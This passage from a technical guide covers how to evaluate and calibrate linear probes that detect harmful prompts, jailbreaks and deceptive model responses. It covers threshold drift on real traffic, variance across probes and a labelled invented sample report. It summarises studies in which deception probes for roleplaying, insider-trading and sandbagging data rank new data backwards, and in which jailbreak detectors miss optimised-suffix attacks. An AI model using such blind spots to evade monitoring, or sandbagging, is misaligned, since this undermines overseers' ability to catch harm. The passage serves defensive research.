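The best evidence for the dataset explanation comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, who used Alpaca as the safe set for the same Llama model. Their detectors are support vector machines, another kind of simple classifier, and read the last token at the last layer. The detectors were more than 99% accurate on held-out data from the training datasets. On HarmBench, they caught 29% of the prompts when trained on one harmful dataset and 8% when trained on another.

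In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on HarmBench and Alpaca. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the HarmBench prompts but keep the sentence structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The detector for the Llama model classified only 21% of these harmless prompts as safe. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the detector classified 98% as safe. It evidently relied on the form of the request, though this result may not apply to the middle layers, where Shah and colleagues' ensemble did best on HarmBench.

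An exploratory forum post by Maruyama and Pace supports part of this. They compared seven kinds of harmful prompt with one fixed set of Alpaca prompts throughout the training of another model, Olmo 3 7B. Even near random initialisation, before the model had learned anything about harm, AUROC was about 0.9. It dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 when they reworded the test prompts. However, the seven directions stayed distinct even with the same safe prompts, and privacy violations were furthest from the rest. So a shared baseline doesn't always hide the differences between categories, though they had up to 1,000 training prompts for each category.

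Some evidence favours a real harm direction. GSM8K problems don't look like Alpaca instructions either, yet Shah and colleagues' ensemble classified most of them as safe, so it didn't simply flag everything unlike Alpaca. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* reports, based on removing selected weights, that many kinds of harmful output depend on a compact set of weights. That result is about how models write harmful text, and they may recognise harmful requests through a different mechanism.

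Two rounds of retraining, with different starting weights for every probe, could distinguish between the explanations. In the first round, a developer trains probes to tell questions on harmless topics, such as gardening or cooking, from the same Alpaca prompts. The questions are phrased like the harmful ones, so these probes can learn f but not h. If their weights nearly match those of the harm probes, the common direction mostly reflects the dataset. In the second round, the developer trains each harm probe with its own safe examples, written in the same form as its harmful questions. This removes most of f and the shared baseline. If the 55 weight vectors are still almost parallel, a common representation of harm is the better explanation.

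### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Shah and colleagues do not measure calibration, even on familiar inputs. Even a calibrated ensemble score would need to be corrected where harmful inputs are rarer than in the calibration data.

Write π for the base rate in the calibration data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with score s is harmful are:

P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = π/(1 − π) × P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

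If the base rate changes to π′ and the last fraction stays the same, only the first factor changes. Taking logarithms gives the correction:

new logit = old logit + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π))

For a single linear probe, this only changes the constant b. A score that is calibrated at a base rate of 50% becomes:

| Score at 50% | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
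| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The base-rate correction works only if the score is already calibrated. Suppose an overconfident probe gives 0.99 to inputs that are harmful 90% of the time. At a base rate of 1%, the formula turns 0.99 into 0.50, when the right answer is 0.08. The developer should therefore recalibrate before correcting for the base rate.

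With an ensemble, the base-rate correction should come after the members' scores are combined. Suppose two members score an input 0.90 and 0.99, and their average of 0.945 is calibrated at a base rate of 50%. If the base rate is 1% instead, correcting the average gives 0.15, while correcting each score first and then averaging gives 0.29.

The developer also needs to know the new base rate. If 2% of the traffic is harmful instead of the assumed 1%, the true probability for a score of 0.90 is 0.16, about twice the corrected probability. Estimating such low rates takes many labelled inputs.

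The hardest condition to meet is that scores within each class are distributed as they were in the calibration data. Suppose harmless inputs in the new traffic get a score of 0.90 three times as often as they did in the calibration data, while harmful inputs get it as often as before. At a base rate of 1%, the formula still gives a 0.08 probability that an input with this score is harmful, but the true probability is 0.03.

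Comparing false positive rates is one way to check this condition, because a change in the base rate alone can't alter them. If a threshold flagged 5% of harmless inputs in calibration but flags 15% of harmless inputs in deployment, the harmless inputs have changed, and the base rate formula can't correct the scores.

### Thresholds on real user traffic

Such changes are common. In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested detectors of jailbreak prompts on four language models. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied the probe to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts. They also set a second threshold using ToxicChat. The attack figures are averages over 12 families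 of jailbreak.

| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False alarms on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, a false positive rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but all eight rates in the table are higher. When attacks are rare, the increase greatly reduces the Llama-2 probe's precision. If 1% of prompts are attacks and the threshold catches 95.4% of them, raising the share of harmless prompts flagged from 5% to 19.8% lowers precision from 16% to 5%.

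Part of the problem is that the probe's training data include other Dolly prompts, which probably helps explain why Dolly prompts get low scores and produce a low threshold. That can't be the whole cause, because two detectors that don't train on Dolly, one based on gradients and one on how predictable the text is, also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat for all four models.

Setting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms back to around 5%, but the probes then caught far fewer attacks. At a stricter limit of 1%, they caught 19% to 42% of attacks, despite mean AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95. The averages also hide complete failures. On one family of attacks, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, the Vicuna probe had an AUROC of 0.885 but caught none at the 5% limit. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a fixed false positive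 rate, measured on traffic like that in deployment.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found an even larger change. They set the threshold of a middle-layer probe to block 1% of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that language models often refuse. Both sets are harder than ordinary traffic, since the harmless JailbreakBench prompts are written to match harmful ones, so 26% is not an estimate for normal use.

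Their probes also responded to the source of a text. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it also separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUROC of 0.79. An early-layer probe scored 0.64 and 0.87 on the same two tasks, so it was better at telling the harmless collections apart than at detecting harm.

### Deception probes that rank new data backwards

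A moved threshold or a poor base rate estimate doesn't change how a probe ranks inputs, but on some new data the ranking itself fails. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes that distinguish honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A follow-up in August 2026 used three of the same datasets with five smaller models of 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The datasets cover roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

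The follow-up trained one probe per dataset for each model. On held-out responses from the same dataset, mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Testing each probe on the other two datasets gave 30 results with a mean AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

That mean combines two kinds of failure. The five probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging responses had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually scored honest responses above deceptive ones. The other 25 results average 0.52, close to chance. Reversing the sign of the five backward probes would raise their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the sign was wrong. Neither the base rate correction nor temperature scaling can reverse a ranking.

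The probes may have learned the datasets' formats, since the roleplaying responses are free text and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that it could use an easy shortcut. The follow-up doesn't refute the original result, because the small models only read responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, and their activations may contain less information about whether that model was being deceptive.

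### When combining layers helps on new benchmarks

Ensembles can also improve performance on new inputs. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested detectors of harmful prompts on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. In one experiment, they trained the detectors on all seven benchmarks and tested them on held-out prompts from each. In another, they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, leaving out each in turn. Their multi-layer detectors calculate a score at every layer and combine the scores with a logistic regression. Geometry-Lite summarises how the scores change across the layers before applying the regression.

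| Detector | Mean AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Mean AUROC, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, difference-of-means probes | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| All layers, logistic regression probes | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Combining logistic regression probes from all layers raised AUROC by 0.013 on familiar benchmarks and by 0.047 on new ones. The probes all train on the same prompts, so the gain came from reading different layers. The combining rule learns a weight for each layer instead of taking the maximum, as Shah and colleagues do.

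The ensemble of difference-of-means probes had the lowest AUROC of the four on familiar benchmarks, but on new ones it matched the ensemble of logistic regression probes. Sim and Park attribute this to how well each kind of probe separates safe from unsafe prompts. On the three benchmarks they had classified as hard in advance, the logistic regression scores of safe and unsafe prompts were 2.80 standard deviations apart in training and 0.85 on the held-out benchmark. For difference-of-means probes, the distance fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. Some of the larger drop is ordinary overfitting, since the 2.80 was measured on the probes' training prompts.

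The gain from combining layers was uneven. The difference-of-means ensemble raised AUROC from 0.751 to 0.877 on ToxicChat but lowered it from 0.754 to 0.733 on BeaverTails. Recall also remained poor at a low false positive rate. With that rate set at 5%, Geometry-Lite caught an average of 29% of unsafe prompts when one of the three hard benchmarks was held out.

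## How to assess each probe when training data are shared

A developer who tests ten probes before deploying them needs to know how good those ten probes are, but one who is choosing a probe design, or who plans to retrain every month, needs to know how good the procedure that produced them is.

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) distinguish risk from expected risk in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. Risk is the average error that one model, trained on one dataset, makes on new data from the same distribution. Expected risk averages this error over all training sets of the same size. To estimate risk, the developer keeps the probes fixed and measures how results vary with the test inputs. Estimating expected risk requires retraining the probes on resampled data.

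A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on its reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts. On the Mistral model, MTK caught between 0% and 100% of one attack family, depending on the draw. This is an extreme case, because the attacks in that family all contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Still, testing with a single reference set could not have revealed this variation, however many test prompts were used.

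### Why the spread across probes is misleading

A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the K probes' accuracies by √K. If ten probes have a mean accuracy of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.02, this gives a standard error of 0.0063.

That figure doesn't measure the uncertainty about the trained probes. Ten exact copies of one probe would have a standard deviation of zero, so the shortcut would give a standard error of zero. If the test set has 500 inputs, the true standard error of one copy's accuracy, or of the mean accuracy of all ten, is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) = 0.011.

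The shortcut also fails for the procedure, because it treats the accuracies as independent. When probes share training data, an unlucky sample lowers all their accuracies together, and this common shift doesn't appear in the spread. Let ρ be the correlation between two probes' accuracies over repeated draws of the data. A lemma in Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* implies that the true variance of the mean is, on average, larger than the shortcut's estimate by a factor of:

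1 + Kρ / (1 − ρ)

With ten probes and a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 24, so the shortcut's standard error is almost five times too small.

Training with several random seeds doesn't solve the problem of shared training data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured sources of variation on five tasks and found that changing only a network's initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as resampling the data.

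### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

Any two probes from ten-fold cross-validation share eight of their nine training folds, so the ten results are correlated, but the size of the correlation is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the share of the data used for testing, which is 1/10 here. If S is the standard deviation of the fold results, the variance of their mean becomes:

S² × (1/K + test size / training size)

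With ten folds, the bracketed term is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 0.1, so the correction multiplies the standard error by √2.11, or about 1.45. In the example, the standard error rises from 0.0063 to 0.0092.

Nadeau and Bengio derived this correction for repeated random splits. They assumed that the loss on a test input depends on the input and the size of the training set, but not on which examples the set contains. For ordinary cross-validation, the correction is a rule of thumb, and it can be too small when results depend heavily on which examples are in the training set.

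No formula can remove this problem in general. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. With n inputs and m in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is:

σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one input. ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which come from the same trained model. γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds, whose models share training data. Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of errors. To match the three terms above, the weights must add up to 1. But the expected value of each product also includes the squared mean error, which cancels only if the weights add up to 0. Both conditions can't hold,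 so no unbiased estimator exists. One run of cross-validation gives only one value of the average, which isn't enough to tell how much the average would vary.

The uncorrected intervals can be far too narrow. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated logistic regression with 90 examples and 1,000 features, a ratio similar to that of many probes. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

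Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested 95% intervals on more than 1,700 datasets, running cross-validation on half of each dataset and measuring AUROC on the other half. The usual intervals contained this held-out AUROC only 55% of the time, and those with the Nadeau-Bengio correction about 76% of the time. Both figures understate how often the intervals contain the true AUROC, because the held-out AUROC is about as noisy as the cross-validation estimate. Even a perfect 95% interval would contain the held-out AUROC only about 83% of the time.

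Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used 100,000 extra examples as their reference, which avoids this problem. For all but very small datasets, they recommend the Nadeau-Bengio correction with at least 25 random splits, each using 90% of the data for training. With 25 splits, the standard error is S × √(1/25 + 1/9) = 0.39 × S. More splits barely reduce it, because they reuse the same data. The study covers error rates and Brier scores but not F1 or AUROC.

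To assess an ensemble's training procedure this way, the developer retrains all the members on each split and evaluates their combined output. This takes little compute for linear probes because the developer can store and reuse the language model's activations. The eight steps below assess the trained probes.

### Steps 1 and 2: split the data and keep every score

The developer first groups inputs that come from the same prompt, including paraphrases, translations and harmless rewrites of harmful requests, and also groups near-duplicates from different datasets. The developer then puts each whole group into the training, recalibration or test set. Mishra and colleagues did this with their medical questions, keeping the correct and wrong answers to each question, in all four styles, in the same set. The developer also sets aside a few whole sources for step 8.

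Choices such as the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights are part of training, so they should be made without the test data. Roth found that choosing among model configurations by their test results raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average. Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each condition on the test set, so their AUROCs are probably somewhat too high. Tehabsim and colleagues avoided this by using cross-validation on the training data to choose their probe's layer.

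In step 2, the developer runs every probe on the same test inputs and saves a table with one row per input. Each row holds the prompt group, the source, the label and every probe's score. If the probes detect different categories of harm, each row needs a separate label for each category. A request labelled only as fraud may also involve cybercrime, so a missing label should stay blank rather than count as harmless.

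A shared test set makes comparisons more precise. Suppose probe A is right on 94% of 1,000 inputs and probe B on 92%. From these figures alone, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so the 2-point gap could be due to chance. Suppose the per-input results also show that only A is right on 35 inputs and only B on 15. The standard error is then √(35 + 15)/1,000, or 0.7 points, and the gap is almost three times the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison for language models. It works especially well for probes with shared training data, because their common mistakes cancel out of the difference.

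### Step 3: report each probe separately

For each probe, the developer reports:

- the number of harmful and harmless test inputs, and the base rate
- recall and false positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, each with an interval
- the Brier score
- the calibration intercept and slope
- a reliability diagram

The Wilson interval suits recall and the false positive rate because it stays between 0 and 1 and works with small samples. For an observed rate p among n inputs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

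(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A probe that catches 90 of 100 harmful inputs has a recall of 0.90, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.94. If it catches 9 of 10, the recall is still 0.90, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98.

To get the calibration intercept a and slope b, the developer fits a logistic regression to the test labels:

log-odds of harm = a + b × logit of the score

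This is the equation for Platt scaling, used here to measure miscalibration rather than correct it. A calibrated probe has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 0.5. Of the three example probes with 90% accuracy, the one that scores inputs 0.99 or 0.01 has a slope of 0.48, and the one that scores them 0.60 or 0.40 has a slope of 5.4. When the slope is near 1, a negative intercept means the scores are too high throughout. A probe can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be miscalibrated in part of its range, so the list also includes the reliability diagram.

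### Step 4: resample whole prompts for all probes together

The Wilson interval assumes that test inputs are independent, but four paraphrases of one request are not. The formula for the effective number of members also applies to paraphrases. If results for the four paraphrases have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent inputs. A test set of 250 requests, each in four versions, then counts as 400 independent inputs instead of 1,000.

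Miller found that this mattered even more in practice on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when calculated as if the questions were independent and 1.34 points when calculated by passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

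The bootstrap works with groups of any size. The developer randomly draws prompt groups with replacement, as many as the original test set contains, and keeps all of each group's inputs and every probe's scores for them. The developer then recalculates all the results, including the ensemble's, and repeats the process about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each measure form its interval.

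Each resample must use the same groups of inputs for all probes to preserve the correlation between their errors. Suppose ten probes each have an accuracy of 0.94 on 1,000 independent inputs, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.65. The standard error of their mean accuracy is then 0.0062. Resampling separately for each probe would treat their errors as independent and give 0.0024.

These intervals apply to inputs like those in the test set, not to unseen kinds of attack, as Tehabsim and colleagues note about their own bootstrap intervals.

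### Steps 5 and 6: measure overlap, then remove each probe

Step 5 is to report the error correlation and disagreement rate for every pair of probes. Reporting these separately for harmful and harmless inputs helps, since two probes may miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different inputs.

In step 6, the developer removes one probe at a time, combines the remaining scores, refits the recalibration map and measures how the ensemble's results change. If removing a probe raises the Brier score, the probe was helping.

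A change near zero is harder to interpret. For example, an ensemble might contain three probes, A, B and C, that are each 80% accurate on a balanced test set. A and B make independent mistakes, and C is an exact copy of B. After isotonic recalibration with plenty of data, the ensemble has a Brier score of 0.118.

| Removed | Brier score of the rest |
|---|---|
| A | 0.160 |
| B | 0.118 |
| C | 0.118 |
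| B and C | 0.160 |

Removing B or C alone changes nothing, so a developer might conclude that both are useless and delete them. That would do as much harm as removing A. The assessment should therefore also test the effect of removing probes with highly correlated errors as a group.

If the developer plans to drop probes based on these results, the removal test should use part of the recalibration data. Otherwise, the developer chooses the final ensemble partly because it happened to do well on the test set.

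### Steps 7 and 8: test the combined score, then try new sources

In step 7, the developer combines the members' scores, fits the recalibration map and sets the threshold on the recalibration set, and then freezes both. The developer then produces the same test-set report for the frozen ensemble as for each probe in step 3. The right comparison is with the best single probe recalibrated on the same data, because a comparison with raw probes would credit the ensemble with an improvement that comes from recalibration.

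Step 8 repeats the test, without refitting anything, on sources that no probe trained on. Even a formal guarantee can fail on such sources. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict when a robot is about to fail. They chose its threshold by a method that limits both false alarms and missed failures with high probability, provided that new tasks resemble the calibration data. Both limits held in every certified run on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs.

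A source's resemblance to the training data may not predict how well a probe works on it. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on two other exam collections. Mean AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and by 0.21 on the other. Rewriting questions from the harder collection in the style of the training data did not help. On patients' forum questions, which look less like the training data than either exam collection does, probes on the two larger language models still had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70.

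The developer should therefore report each new source separately. Ten thousand inputs from one forum give a precise result for that forum but little evidence of how the probe will perform on another. If traffic changes over time, one of the new sources should be more recent than all the training data. Roth found that random splits overstated AUROC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with real timestamps, compared with training on earlier data and testing on later data.

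### Rare harms with few positives

Some categories of harm may have only five examples in the test set. A probe that catches all five has a recall of 1, with a Wilson interval from 0.57 to 1. Combining the developer's results for all the categories can narrow such intervals.

This approach, called partial pooling, assumes that the probes' true recalls vary around a common average. Suppose that the average is 0.90 and that the variation between probes gives it the same weight as 20 extra harmful inputs, of which 18 are caught. The pooled estimate for a probe that catches k of n inputs is then:

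(k + 18) / (n + 20)

| Caught | Raw recall | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 40 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a bad probe. The probe in the second row caught only two of five inputs, which gives a raw interval for recall of 0.12 to 0.77. A probe with a true recall of 0.90 would catch two or fewer of five less than 1% of the time. Yet the second-row probe's pooled recall is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.93, so it looks only slightly worse than the others.

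The developer should always report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates and use the counts to look for failing probes. Pooling works better among similar categories, such as several kinds of fraud, than across all harms. A rare and serious harm still needs more test examples, because its pooled estimate comes mostly from the other probes.

### The worst of many probes

When a developer tests many probes, one of them will look bad by chance. Suppose every probe has a true recall of 0.90 and is tested on its own 100 harmful inputs, so the standard error is 0.03. The lowest recall among ten such probes will be about 0.85 on average, and the lowest among 55 about 0.83.

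A probe with a true recall of 0.90 has a 1% chance of catching 82 or fewer of 100 inputs. The chance that at least one of ten such probes catches that few is 10%, and for 55 probes it is 42%. A result of 82 is therefore weak evidence that the worst of 55 probes has a true recall below 0.90, although it would be fairly strong evidence if the developer had chosen that probe in advance.

Holm's method corrects for making many comparisons. With ten probes, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, or 0.005, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, until one fails. The probe that caught 82 has a p-value of 0.01, so it doesn't pass. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to all the comparisons, not only those a user might choose to report.

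The correction wrongly flags fewer probes, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. For a safety probe, a missed failure may do more harm than an unnecessary check, so it is usually better to test a probe with a suspicious result on new harmful inputs. If it again catches only 82 of 100, chance is no longer a good explanation. The new result is also a fairer estimate of the probe's recall, because the developer didn't use those inputs to select it.

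### Detectors that only rank or filter

Calibration may matter little if no one reads the score as a probability, as with Anthropic's and Google's detectors. If a team reviews the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day, only the order of the scores matters, so the useful measures are how many of the 100 are harmful and what share of all harmful conversations they include. For a filter that sends suspicious inputs to a slower check, the developer needs to know the recall and the share of traffic sent on.

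Calibration matters again if several probes feed the same queue. If a fraud probe's scores are too high, harmless conversations about money will displace real threats found by the other probes, even if each probe ranks its own category perfectly.

Calibration also matters if the developer sets the threshold by weighing missed attacks against false alarms. If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag every input whose probability of harm is above 10%. With uncalibrated scores, however, an input that scores 0.10 could have a probability of harm far from 10%.

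### A sample report for an invented ensemble

The ensemble in this report is invented, and so are all its numbers.

Three linear probes read layers 12, 18 and 24 of one language model to detect harmful requests. All three were trained on the same 4,000 prompts from customer chats. The test set contains 1,000 other customer prompts, of which 200 are harmful. No two test prompts come from the same prompt group, so Wilson intervals apply. The ensemble counts how many probes score an input above 0.5 and converts the count into a probability, using a map fitted on a separate recalibration set. It flags inputs with a probability above 0.5, which happens when at least two probes score the input above 0.5.

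**Individual results.** Mean accuracy is 0.929 and mean F1 is 0.830. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Brier score | Intercept | Slope | Rise in ensemble's Brier score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.7%) | 0.055 | −0.20 | 0.62 | 0.007 (0.003 to 0.011) |
| Layer 18 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.90) | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.7%) | 0.059 | −0.10 | 0.58 | 0.004 (0.000 to 0.008) |
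| Layer 24 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.88) | 6.0% (4.6% to 7.9%) | 0.068 | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.006) |
| Ensemble | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) | 4.0% (2.8% to 5.6%) | 0.045 | −0.07 | 1.02 | |

The probes' raw scores are too extreme. After recalibration, the best single probe, at layer 12, has a Brier score of 0.050, and the ensemble improves on that by 0.005. The data don't show clearly whether the layer 24 probe helps.

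The correlations between the probes' errors range from 0.43 to 0.51. Two probes disagree on 6.9% of inputs on average, but they would have to disagree on 10.6% for the vote share to be calibrated, so the raw vote share is overconfident.

**Combined score.** The new source is a public forum with 400 labelled inputs, 40 of them harmful. No probe trained on it.

| Votes | Reported probability | Harmful, customer test set | Harmful, forum |
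|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 150 of 166 (90%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| 2 | 0.58 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| 1 | 0.20 | 14 of 62 (23%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| 0 | 0.02 | 10 of 730 (1.4%) | 7 of 291 (2.4%) |

On the forum, recall falls to 0.70 (0.55 to 0.82) and the false positive rate rises to 10% (7.3% to 13.5%). The forum's lower base rate would reduce the probability for three votes from 0.92 to 0.84, but only 58% of the inputs with three votes are harmful (42% to 72%). The inputs themselves must therefore differ, and correcting for the base rate alone would not fix the scores.

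The developer retrained the whole ensemble on 25 random splits of the training data. Mean accuracy was 0.941, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across splits. With the Nadeau-Bengio correction, the 95% interval is 0.929 to 0.953.

The developer may show reviewers of customer chats the reported probabilities as long as about 20% of the inputs are harmful. If the rate drops to 1%, only about 18% of flags will be correct, and the developer must adjust the probabilities for the new base rate. On the forum, the developer may use the ensemble only to decide which posts to review first until it has been recalibrated on labelled forum posts and tested on others.
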